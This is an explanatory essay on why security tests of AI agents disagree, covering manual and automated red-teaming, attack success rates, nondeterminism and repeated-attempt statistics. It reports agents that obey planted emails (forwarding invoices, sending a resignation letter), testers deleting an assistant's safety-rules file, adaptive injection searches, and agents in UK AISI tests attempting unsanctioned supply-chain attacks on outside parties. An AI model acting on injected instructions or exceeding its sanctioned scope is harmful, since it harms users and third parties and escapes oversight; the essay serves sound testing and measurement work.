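# Reproducibility in the security testing of AI agents: why human testers disagree and what automation changes

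## How AI agents are tested for security, by hand and by machine

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as sending mail, running code or opening files. Companies check the security of their agents through red-teaming, in which people or programs attack an agent with permission to find its weaknesses before an outsider does. Two people who test the same agent by hand may find different weaknesses and disagree about how serious they are. A common argument for automation is that a program would not have this problem, but whether that is true depends on why the testers disagree.

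### Why tools make an attack more serious

Most agents run in a loop. The model receives a task from its user, then repeatedly chooses a next step, calls a tool and reads the result until it finishes or reaches a stopping rule. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of an incoming email reach the model as one continuous sequence. Markers label who supplied each part, but the model's architecture doesn't keep the parts separate, as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

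In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads, to make it act against its user or operator. The injection is direct if the attacker types it to the agent, and indirect if it is in a web page, document or email that the agent fetches.

An AI office assistant might read a worker's mail, open files and send messages. Someone posing as a supplier sends the worker an email that, a few lines down, asks the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. When the worker later asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads this email along with the rest. If it forwards the invoice, the attack has worked, and the worker may see only the summary.

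The example is invented, but it closely resembles a hypothetical one in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), in which a planted email gets a browser agent to forward tax documents. The same post describes an attack that OpenAI's automated attacker found against the company's own agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent came across a planted email and sent a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive.

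When a chatbot is tricked, it produces bad text, but someone still has to act on that text before it causes harm. An agent can act on its own, using whatever access its owner gave it. In a 2026 account published on Mondaq, a team of testers describes taking full control of a consumer assistant's computing environment using only the built-in chat window. The assistant's safety rules were in an ordinary text file that its own account could edit, and the testers deleted the rules. The team is describing its own paid testing service, and the case illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common it is.

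### A manual test, from the brief to the report

The outline of a manual test is older than AI agents. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) covered how to plan, conduct and evaluate tests on ordinary computer systems. Newer guides divide the work differently but keep much the same order. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide for agents has four phases (preparation, execution, analysis and reporting), according to the summary in *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, while OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists a manual with eight phases.

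The owner and the testers first agree on the scope of the test, including the test accounts, the data the testers may touch, the actions they must not take, when they must stop, and whom to call if they find something urgent. For the office assistant, that might mean a dummy mailbox full of fake invoices and an outside address that the testers control. The owner also chooses the testers, decides which version of the system they will see, and writes their instructions. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI makes these choices. The paper draws mostly on experience with chat and image models, but the choices are the same for an agent. Testers use an early version without safeguards to find out what the model is capable of, and the finished product to find out what an attacker could do with it. Some of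 OpenAI's testers receive open-ended instructions, while others receive named areas to test, specific threats to imitate and a set form for their results.

Next the tester explores what the assistant can do, such as whether it opens attachments and whether it asks before writing to an address it has never used. The practitioners in the Mondaq account say this stage often reveals abilities the product team did not know it had shipped, because a feature added for convenience turns out to run any command a user types.

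Next, the tester attacks the assistant. They plant a message, give the assistant an ordinary request and watch what happens. Then they change something, such as the pretext, the place where the message sits or the request that leads the assistant to it, and try again. No brief can list every variation in advance, so much of this stage depends on the tester's own ideas and judgment, including when to give up on one idea and move to another.

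The tester keeps a record during the test. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI usually asks for the exact prompts and responses, the category of the problem, a risk level on a fixed scale, and notes on how the tester chose that level. An agent test also needs a log of the tool calls and of what changed in the mailbox, because an assistant can say it sent a message when it didn't.

A reviewer, who may also be the tester, then decides whether each attack succeeded. This is easy if the assistant forwarded the invoice, but harder if it wrote the forwarding message and then asked the worker to confirm it, or if it forwarded the wrong invoice. The standard for judging an attack may not exist yet when the attack takes place. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a key step after a campaign is to work out whether an example falls under existing policy, whether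 it breaks that policy, and whether the company needs a new one.

Last, the reviewer rates severity and the team writes its report. The report normally lists findings, each a distinct weakness that at least one successful attack has shown. Ten emails that exploit the same missing confirmation step are one finding, or perhaps two, depending on who groups them. In OpenAI's campaigns, the tester who finds a problem also assigns its first risk level.

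### The parts of a pipeline

A pipeline is software that automates the security tests that people do by hand. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used pipeline for testing agents against prompt injection.

AgentDojo builds each test case by pairing an ordinary user task, such as summarizing the day's appointments, with an attacker goal, such as sending a security code to a stranger. The workspace suite has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which makes 240 cases. The Slack, travel and banking suites add 105, 140 and 144, for a total of 629.

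An attack generator turns each goal into text to plant. In AgentDojo, the generator is a function that takes the goal and returns a message for every place in the simulated mailbox, calendar or file store where an outsider could plausibly write.

The agent then runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions do not affect the outside world. When the agent sends an email, for example, the email goes to a simulated outbox. The harness, the software around the model, supplies the agent's tools, memory, prompts and stopping rules.

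A judge makes the reviewer's decision automatically. Many judges are language models that read the transcript. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model, because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too. Instead, for each attacker goal, they wrote a small check of the environment's state after the run. For the office assistant, the check would be whether a message with the invoice attached had gone to the attacker's address. It would give the same result every time for the wrong invoice and for the unsent draft, but the person writing it would still have to decide whether each case counts as a successful attack.

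Finally, the pipeline adds up the scores, usually into an attack success rate, the share of goals or attempts that count as successful. This rate depends a good deal on the counting rule. Debenedetti and colleagues normally run one attack on each case, but they sometimes run several and count the case as a success if any of them works. Hofer and colleagues report a success rate of about 5% against GPT-5, and 30% when a case counts if any of four independent attempts succeeds. Four attempts that each succeed in 5% of cases could break at most 20% of them, so on these rounded figures the two percentages must come from different counts.

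### Fixed suites, adaptive searches and AI testers

Pipelines differ most in how they generate attacks. The simplest kind runs a fixed suite. The main attack in the first AgentDojo experiments was a single template telling the agent that it must carry out the attacker's task before the user's, with the attacker's goal filled in for each case. Anyone who reruns the suite sends the same words. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that blocks any particular attack and little else, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks.

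An adaptive search uses the agent's responses to improve the attack. Hofer and colleagues adapted one such search, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), to agents in AgentDojo. An attacker model writes several candidate injections. The search drops those that no longer address the attack's goal and tries the rest on the agent. An evaluator model scores each response from 1 to 10 for how far the agent seems to be complying with the attacker. The attacker model receives the score, the agent's reply and any tool calls, and writes new versions. The scores only guide the search. AgentDojo's check of the final state determines whether an attack succeeded. On a small open model, Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time, against 24.1% for a method that uses the model's internal gradients. Stronger attacker models wrote better injections, but some with heavy safety training refused to write any.

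*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that its own adaptive method did better than fixed templates on the same AgentDojo suites. Researchers tend to find that their own method does better, but this result fits what Hofer and colleagues saw. OpenAI went further and trained an attacker to test its browser agent. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator predicts the agent's response, and the attacker revises the injection several times before settling on a final version.

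In the most open-ended kind of pipeline, an AI agent acts as the tester: it is given a target and some tools, and decides how to attack. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs of such AI penetration testers, though their target was a deliberately vulnerable computer system, not another agent. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) uses an AI agent to attack agents already in commercial use. Its method records explanations of why an attack works, stated so that further evidence could refute them, whereas most automated methods store prompts or strategies that worked. Such explanations are closer to what a good human tester remembers from one job to the next.

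The more a pipeline resembles a fixed suite, the more it resembles a benchmark, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* would call the border between the two blurred.

 

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes that point about automated approaches in general, but still describes manual testing as critical for finding new kinds of attack.

### The claim that automation cures inconsistency

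The usual case for automation is that programs are faster, cheaper and more consistent than people. The advantages in speed and cost are little disputed, but the claim about consistency needs evidence, and a systematic review would be a natural place to look for it.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) makes the usual claim that human-driven testing "may also introduce inconsistencies" and overlook some attacks, and that automation saves time and money "while improving consistency and comprehensiveness". It gives no number or citation for either statement. The nearest references, slightly later in the text, support a different point, that automation speeds up the work and assists human experts.

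The review by Srivastava and colleagues counts publications on automated red-teaming (376 in 2022, 2,043 in 2024 and 1,352 in 2025) and measures how often various terms appear in titles, keywords and abstracts. It does not use the studies it collected to compare the findings of two human teams on one system, or the results of one pipeline over repeated runs. It does summarize work in which automated prompts beat hand-written ones, but that is evidence about how much a test finds, and a test that finds a lot can still find different things each time.

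In places they argue against the claim. They say an attack success rate applies to one session and "may not be reproducible", so they suggest averaging over repeated tests. In a footnote, they add that repeatability, meaning that the same test gives the same result when run again, conflicts with how generative models work. They also warn that the choice of automated judge can reverse the conclusion about a defence. Yet in their discussion they credit automated frameworks with having expanded the "repeatability" of red-teaming. Perhaps they only mean that a program is easy to run again, which is true but does not guarantee the same result.

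So after the review, the claim is still a reasonable guess. A program does not get tired or skip part of the brief, and a fixed suite sends the same messages every time. But a person still writes the program's goals, and Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) find in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that the wording of such instructions changes how often automated attacks succeed.

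Two tests of the office assistant can part in four places, whether people or programs run them:

- **The instructions.** One brief asks for ways to get documents out of the mailbox, and another asks for anything that looks wrong.
- **The search for attacks.** One tester thinks of posing as a supplier and another never does, or an attacker model follows a different branch.
- **The agent's behaviour.** The assistant forwards the invoice on one run and ignores the same planted email on the next.
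- **The judgement of the outcome.** The assistant drafts the message without sending it, and one reviewer or judge counts that as a success while another does not.

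## What it means for two tests of the same agent to disagree

Suppose Anna and Ben each spend a week testing the office assistant. Anna's one finding is that a planted email got the assistant to forward an invoice to an outside address. Ben sent thirty planted emails, none of which worked, and he reports that the assistant resists prompt injection. Anna's finding conflicts with Ben's conclusion, but not with his observation that his thirty emails failed. The company that paid for both reports will probably just say that its testers disagree.

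### Findings, rates and verdicts

People draw three kinds of conclusion from a security test. "This attack worked once" describes an event. "Attacks of this kind work at this rate" is an estimate that also covers attacks nobody ran. "The agent is secure enough" is a verdict that depends on both what the agent does and what its owner stands to lose.

Anna claims that at least one email works, and one good log of that happening is enough to establish it. Ben's thirty failures don't contradict her, because they show only that thirty particular emails didn't work on the day he sent them. Both testers would be right even if one of Ben's emails matched Anna's word for word, since the assistant doesn't behave the same way on every run.

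The problem arises when Ben generalizes from his tests to the claim that the assistant "resists prompt injection." If he means that no planted email works, Anna's email disproves the claim. If he means that few work, her one success hardly counts against it, but his thirty failures are only weak evidence for it. Even if one such email in twenty works, a tester who sends thirty will see no success about a fifth of the time. Anna would also be overgeneralizing if she wrote that the assistant obeys any stranger who emails it.

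### A leak that happens only once

Suppose that the assistant sent the mailbox password to the outside address on a single run, and that Ben has since resent the same email twenty times without effect. Those failed repeats could seem like a reason to drop the finding. *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), a superseded set of rules from the Association for Computing Machinery for checking the software and data behind research papers, states that an experimental result "is not fully established unless it can be independently reproduced".

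That standard suits a claim about how the assistant generally behaves, but the claim that it leaked the password is about one run. If the log shows the message leaving and the password is in the outside mailbox, the leak happened. On a live system, the owner would have to change the password whether or not anyone could reproduce the leak. Ben's reruns don't show that the leak was a fluke either, because an attack that works one time in fifty will fail on all of twenty reruns about two times in three.

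The failure to reproduce does limit what Anna and the company can learn from the attack. She may suspect that mentioning an audit in the email caused the leak, but she can't test this by changing the wording if nothing she sends works a second time. She also can't give a useful success rate for the attack. If the company changes the assistant's instructions and the attack then fails, nobody can tell whether the change helped, because the attack nearly always failed before.

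The finding could still be false, though rerunning the test is a poor way to find out. The model may have made up a string that looks like a password. The assistant may have reported sending a message that never went out. Anna may have pasted the password into the planted email herself while setting up the test. Someone has to check the record of the run for each of these errors, so the reliability of a one-off finding depends on the quality of that record.

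### Repeatability, reproducibility, reliability and validity

Once a test produces a number, metrology, the science of measurement, has exact terms for how well two results agree. In the international vocabulary of the field, JCGM (2012), a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies, starts from precision, which is how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under stated conditions. The other terms depend on the conditions:

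- **Repeatability** is precision when the procedure, the operators, the measuring system, the operating conditions and the place all stay the same, over a short period.
- **Intermediate precision** is precision when the procedure and the place stay the same over a longer period, but other things, such as the operators or the equipment, may change.
- **Reproducibility** is precision when the places, operators and measuring systems differ. The different systems may also use different procedures.

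Say Anna sends her email fifty times on Monday morning and it works 11 times, then sends it fifty more times that afternoon and it works 13 times. Her rate repeats well, at 22% and 26%, although she couldn't have predicted the result of any single run. If Ben then writes his own emails in another office, the rate also reproduces if he gets 24%, but not if he gets 4%. If Anna returns in three months and gets 40%, she should first check whether the vendor has replaced the model, because if so, she has tested a different agent.

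JCGM advises anyone reporting such results to list which conditions changed and which didn't, as far as that is practical. This matters for agents because "a second team confirmed it" could mean that new people sent the same emails, or that they wrote new emails, used another harness and applied another definition of success. In a standard on the precision of measurement methods, ISO (1994) expects results to vary more between operators than when one operator repeats a measurement. Anna and Ben have more room to differ than the operators in that standard, who all follow a set method, because they invent much of their method as they go.

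Computing researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" in different ways. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the original set-up, and "replicated" when a different team obtains it with its own set-up. Until May 2020 ACM used the two words the other way round, and it did not change the badges on older papers. A "reproduced" badge from 2019 therefore means what "replicated" means now.

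| What changes between the two tests | JCGM's term | ACM's term since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Repeatability | Repeatability |
| The team, but not the set-up or the place | Intermediate precision | Reproducibility |
| The team, the set-up and the place | Reproducibility | Replicability |

For two testers who devise their own attacks, the metrological sense of reproducibility is the one that fits.

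Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Its November 2022 methodology calls the repeatability and reproducibility of results a universal principle, although its list of terms defines neither word. The evaluator must document each penetration test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it and get an equivalent result. Details such as timestamps may differ from what the evaluator expected, but the overall result should be identical. This is a fair requirement for most ordinary software, but Anna's email worked in 11 of 50 runs, so a colleague who followed her instructions perfectly would most likely see it fail on a single try.

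The methodology is less strict about how evaluators come up with their tests. It allows for evaluators being unable to describe in advance how they will search public sources for possible weaknesses, because each discovery can change the direction of the search. It also distinguishes "checking", which means reaching a verdict by a simple comparison and takes no expertise, from "examining", which means reaching one by expert analysis. A person or a program can check whether the invoice is in the outbox, but the evaluator must examine whether the product resists an attacker of a given ability. A pipeline can take over the checking fairly easily, but that leaves the examining, where experts are most likely to differ.

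The concepts of reliability and validity come from the social sciences. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and her colleagues treat reliability as a matter of sampling variation, meaning how much a result would change with a new sample. Validity is how well an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure, and bias and systematic mismeasurement reduce it. JCGM makes a similar distinction between random error, which varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next, and systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging over many runs reduces random error but not systematic error.

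A test can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still invalid. Suppose a pipeline plants Anna's email, then searches the assistant's reply to the worker for the outside address and scores the run as safe if the address is missing. The assistant forwards the invoice every time but never mentions it, so the pipeline reports zero successful attacks on both Monday and Tuesday. Ben installs the same pipeline in his own office and also gets zero, so the result is reproducible as well as repeatable, but it is wrong because every attack succeeded.

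### What a success rate estimates

We can call this pipeline wrong only if we know what it should have measured. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming often leaves this unsettled. Their examples are jailbreaks, attacks that get a chat model to comply with requests it should refuse, but they expect the argument to apply to attack success rates in general.

They compare an attack success rate to the result of a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. The difference within the trial is certain, but doctors care about it because it lets them estimate survival among patients who weren't in the trial. Whether the new treatment is better is a further question, which also involves side effects and perhaps cost. Similarly, an attack success rate describes the runs that took place, but it is interesting mainly as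 an estimate of what would happen beyond those runs.

For Chouldechova and colleagues, a threat model defines that wider quantity. It has three parts:

- **Success criteria**, *s*, which settle for any goal and response whether the attack succeeded. They describe the ideal standard, and a human reviewer or an automated judge only approximates it.
- **A distribution of goals**, *D*, which settles what the attacker wants and how much each goal counts.
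- **Conditions**, *C*, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

The quantity is then the probability of success,

α = P[*s*(response, goal) = 1],

where the goal comes from *D* and the attack takes place under *C*. The measured success rate is an estimate of α.

For the office assistant, *s* might require that a real invoice reach an address outside the company. *D* might put most of the weight on invoices and a little on passwords. *C* might allow the attacker to send email but not to edit shared files or see the operator's instructions. If Ben's client lets him edit shared files and Anna's does not, their rates estimate different quantities, so Ben could report 30% and Anna 12% without either making a mistake.

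Ready-made tests also imply a threat model, even if nobody chose it for the agent being tested. An overall rate on AgentDojo that counts every case equally gives the workspace suite 38% of the weight because that suite has the most cases. A bank whose agent only makes payments would learn more from the banking suite alone.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing two success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. They find red-teaming studies that do much the same as comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. In one, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the 89% was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt and the 31% on a single response.

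The second condition is measurement validity, which a test can fail because of its goals or its judging. In a comparison of jailbreaks that the paper examines, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts meant to break the usage policies of large AI providers. With no jailbreak at all, the models they tested complied with between 31% and 52% of the prompts. These rates are less alarming given that the prompts include a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Judging can also make two equally secure systems look different if the judge makes different mistakes on each.

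According to the paper, the two conditions together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison, and coherence is also necessary. The second condition is probably stricter than some comparisons need. If a judge misses a quarter of the real successes on each of two agents and raises no false alarms, both measured success rates are too low, but on average they still put the agents in the right order. An owner could use these rates to choose between the two agents, but not to decide whether either is safe to deploy.

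A harder objection is that attackers don't draw their goals from a distribution. Someone who knows one email that works will send it, and a low average success rate over the others doesn't protect the victim. The framework can account for part of this, because *C* can describe an attacker who tries many emails and keeps the best. But the tester then has to find the best email, and a tester who misses it will report too low a rate, however carefully everyone has defined α.

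This may be why Chouldechova and colleagues exempt part of red-teaming from their argument. Testers often use red-teaming as an existence proof, to produce examples of bad behaviour and find problems nobody had thought of. Such work need not measure anything. Anna's forwarded invoice is a good existence proof even without a defined distribution of goals. She still needs success criteria, or she and the company may argue about whether an unsent draft would have counted.

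It is often hard to tell which of the two a red-teaming exercise was meant to be. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) looked at six exercises on language models and chatbots, including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Developers hoped a broad aim would bring in more varied attacks, but some testers with limited time kept returning to one area because harmful output was easy to get there. A success rate from such an exercise would partly reflect which areas the testers found easiest to attack. Feffer and colleagues want organizers to answer several questions beforehand, including what threat model the exercise probes and whether anyone could reproduce it.

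### When an agent is secure enough

Even a valid attack success rate doesn't determine the verdict. Two owners can agree that 2% of planted emails work and still make opposite decisions, because one owner's assistant handles lunch orders and the other's handles payroll.

Common Criteria deals with this by tying each verdict to an attacker's capability. At the lowest level of its vulnerability assessment, a product passes if it resists an attacker with "basic" attack potential, a grade based on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. If an evaluator finds a weakness that only a more capable attacker could exploit, they record it as a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass. Two evaluators can therefore both follow the rules when one reports a weakness and the other passes the product.

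The verdict also assumes a particular setting. Under the general model in Common Criteria (2022), evaluators accept the stated assumptions about the product's surroundings without testing them. An evaluation of the office assistant might assume that a mail filter blocks unknown outside addresses. Owners are supposed to check that the threats and surroundings in the evaluation match their own. If they differ, owners can't rely on the result. According to the standard, unknown vulnerabilities will probably come to light once a product is in use, and the old verdict may then no longer hold.

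Ben could have written that the assistant resisted thirty emails from an attacker who could only send mail and had a week to try. Anna's finding would then have added to his report instead of contradicting it.

### Opposed conclusions about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

A published dispute over two chat models involved the same step from results to a general conclusion. Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts covered 16 categories of forbidden use, with ten prompts in each. One category was political activities, which OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest rate of any category, despite what they called OpenAI's explicit prohibition.

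Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts with OpenAI's policy and judged that answering one would clearly violate it, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would clearly be allowed. They call the original conclusion misleading and the measurement behind it invalid. On their reading, a model could refuse the one clear violation, answer the other nine and still get a success rate of 90%.

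Chu and colleagues and their critics agree that the models answered the prompts. Chu and colleagues calculated a rate from those answers and used it to conclude that the models kept to a policy poorly. The critics deny that the rate measures violations of the policy. They don't claim that either model was secure against political misuse, and their reading of the prompts wouldn't support that claim. Seven of the ten prompts are borderline, so another group of readers could well sort them differently, and running the models again would not settle which group was right.

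## Chance and configuration in the agent under test

Anna sent the office assistant the same email 50 times in one morning, changing nothing between runs, and the attack worked 11 times. If she and Ben had each sent it only a few times, chance alone could have led them to opposite reports. They might also have been testing slightly different agents without realizing it.

### Why the same email works only sometimes

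A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it calculates a score, z, for every token it knows, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator can usually set. The software draws the next token at random from these probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and at zero the software takes the token with the highest score.

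In an agent, one randomly chosen token can decide the outcome of a test. After reading the planted email, the assistant might have a 20% chance of starting a call to the mail tool and an 80% chance of starting the summary the worker asked for. Each token becomes part of the text the model reads next, so two runs that at first differ by one token can end very differently.

Runs often differ even at temperature zero, which ought to make them identical. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server handles several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab, the same prompt can then produce slightly different token scores on each run. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference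 is enough to change which one the model picks. Successive requests may also go to different machines. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) plots the probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for the single letter "x" over two weeks, and they fluctuate throughout.

Another cause is caching, in which the server saves its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this by sending every request alone, to rule out batching. With the cache off, the outputs were identical token for token, but reusing the cache could change the answer. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

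This numerical noise matters most when the next token is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several models, graphics processors and batch sizes, and found a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. All these studies tested language models answering prompts. An agent calls its model many times in one task, so its runs probably have more chances to diverge.

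Operators who run their own models can remove the noise, but doing so can slow the system. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that use specially written arithmetic routines to produce identical outputs on every run. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed deterministic output slowed a batch of 11 requests by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly keep deterministic serving for debugging.

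### Two testers, two configurations

The assistant's surroundings also change. New mail pushes the planted email further down the inbox, a web page gets a new paragraph, or a search tool returns results in a different order. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, cloud providers may even replace the model with a new version under the same name, though OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer that helps users notice such changes.

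Results also differ because of how the agent was set up. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a prompt injection failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model instead operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Two testers could both report testing Claude Opus 4.6 but have used these different set-ups. Safeguards around the model also affect results. For browser agents running Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with its improved safeguards.

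Permissions are easy to get wrong. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had two OpenAI models attack a simulated company network. Both succeeded in every run that finished, 12 out of 12 and 11 out of 11. But a setup error had started them further inside the network than AISI intended, so the consistent results were for the wrong starting position.

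The harness can also distort results. In an earlier study, UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting security puzzles. One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts, usually by submitting the refusal as its answer. Counting those attempts as failures would have understated the model's ability. In a test of an agent's own security, a similar fault would make the agent look more secure than it is, because an assistant with a broken mail tool can't forward an invoice to an attacker.

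### How often equally skilled testers disagree

Even with an identical configuration, chance produces a lot of disagreement. Suppose an attack works with probability p on each attempt, and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose Anna and Ben are equally skilled and each try the same attack five times, with probability p = 0.1 of success on each attempt. Each of them sees only failures with probability 0.9^5 = 0.59, and at least one success with probability 0.41. The probability that one tells the company the attack works and the other says it doesn't is therefore 2 × 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.48.

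A little more testing can make two testers disagree more often. With one attempt each, they disagree only 18% of the time, because both usually fail. Disagreement peaks at about 50% with seven attempts each and falls to 8% with thirty. A tester needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing this attack work at least once.

Reporting counts, such as "one success in five" and "none in five", would avoid much of this conflict.

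### What zero successes can rule out

A tester who never succeeds can still put an upper limit on the success rate. If n attempts all fail, the largest success rate p that would produce n failures at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 95% confidence, Ben's thirty failures rule out a success rate above roughly 10%.

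But they do so only for the kind of attack Ben sent, on the assistant as he found it. The rule treats his emails as a random sample from some larger set, and that set doesn't include attacks he would never have thought of. The 200 failed attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding environment give a limit of 1.5%, but that limit doesn't apply to the graphical interface, where the success rate was 17.8%. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, a later model, in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rule gives a limit of 2.3% for similar scenarios and similar attacks, but it doesn't cover an attacker with a new method.

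*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, describes tests on AgentDojo of agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's workspace suite, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, a weakness that repeating the old attack would not have revealed.

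### When attempts are not independent

CAISI also measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate, using five attacker goals that ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after 25 attempts at each attack.

That is a big increase, but much smaller than the formula predicts. If every attempt had a 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. But p varies between attacks. CAISI found that some goals succeeded far more often than others, and repetition adds little to an attack that nearly always or almost never works. If one attack in ten always works and the other nine never do, the average success rate is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after a hundred. When p varies, the right calculation is to apply the formula to each attack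 and average the results, which always gives a lower figure than putting the average p into the formula.

Newer results follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 after one and fifteen attempts. The table's last column shows what the formula would give if every attempt were independent and as likely to succeed as the first.

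| Agent's model and source | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula with a single p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Schneier on Security) | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
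| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The rows come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the models. They show that nobody can reliably work out the hundred-attempt figure from the one-attempt figure. Testers have to make the hundred attempts, and few developers publish the result. A spring 2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave rates at several attempt counts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

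Attempts can also affect one another. An assistant with a memory might flag the sender after the first suspicious email, so that later attempts fail together. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Fifty attempts on one Monday all use that day's model and inbox, so they are weaker evidence about the assistant in general than fifty attempts over two months would be.

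### A real case: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026 UK AISI discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organizations outside the test. It found unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs across several models. In the most serious case, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on. One transcript was enough to establish that the attempt had happened, but finding out how common such behaviour is took a much larger experiment.

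In September, AISI published such an experiment on OpenAI's models. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave agents difficult security challenges in simulated environments where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They ran each of 100 generated scenarios five times to measure how the agents behaved when nobody was attacking them. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block cyber activity of this kind, were switched off.

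GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never tried, though it faced fewer scenarios.

A tester who made only five runs, each with a scenario picked at random, would have seen no such attack 18% of the time with Astra (0.708^5) and 72% of the time with Sol (0.937^5). Two such testers would have disagreed 40% of the time about whether Sol ever makes such an attack. Running one scenario five times would on average be even more likely to produce no attack, because some scenarios provoke attacks more often than others. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most out-of-scope behaviour from Astra in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs.

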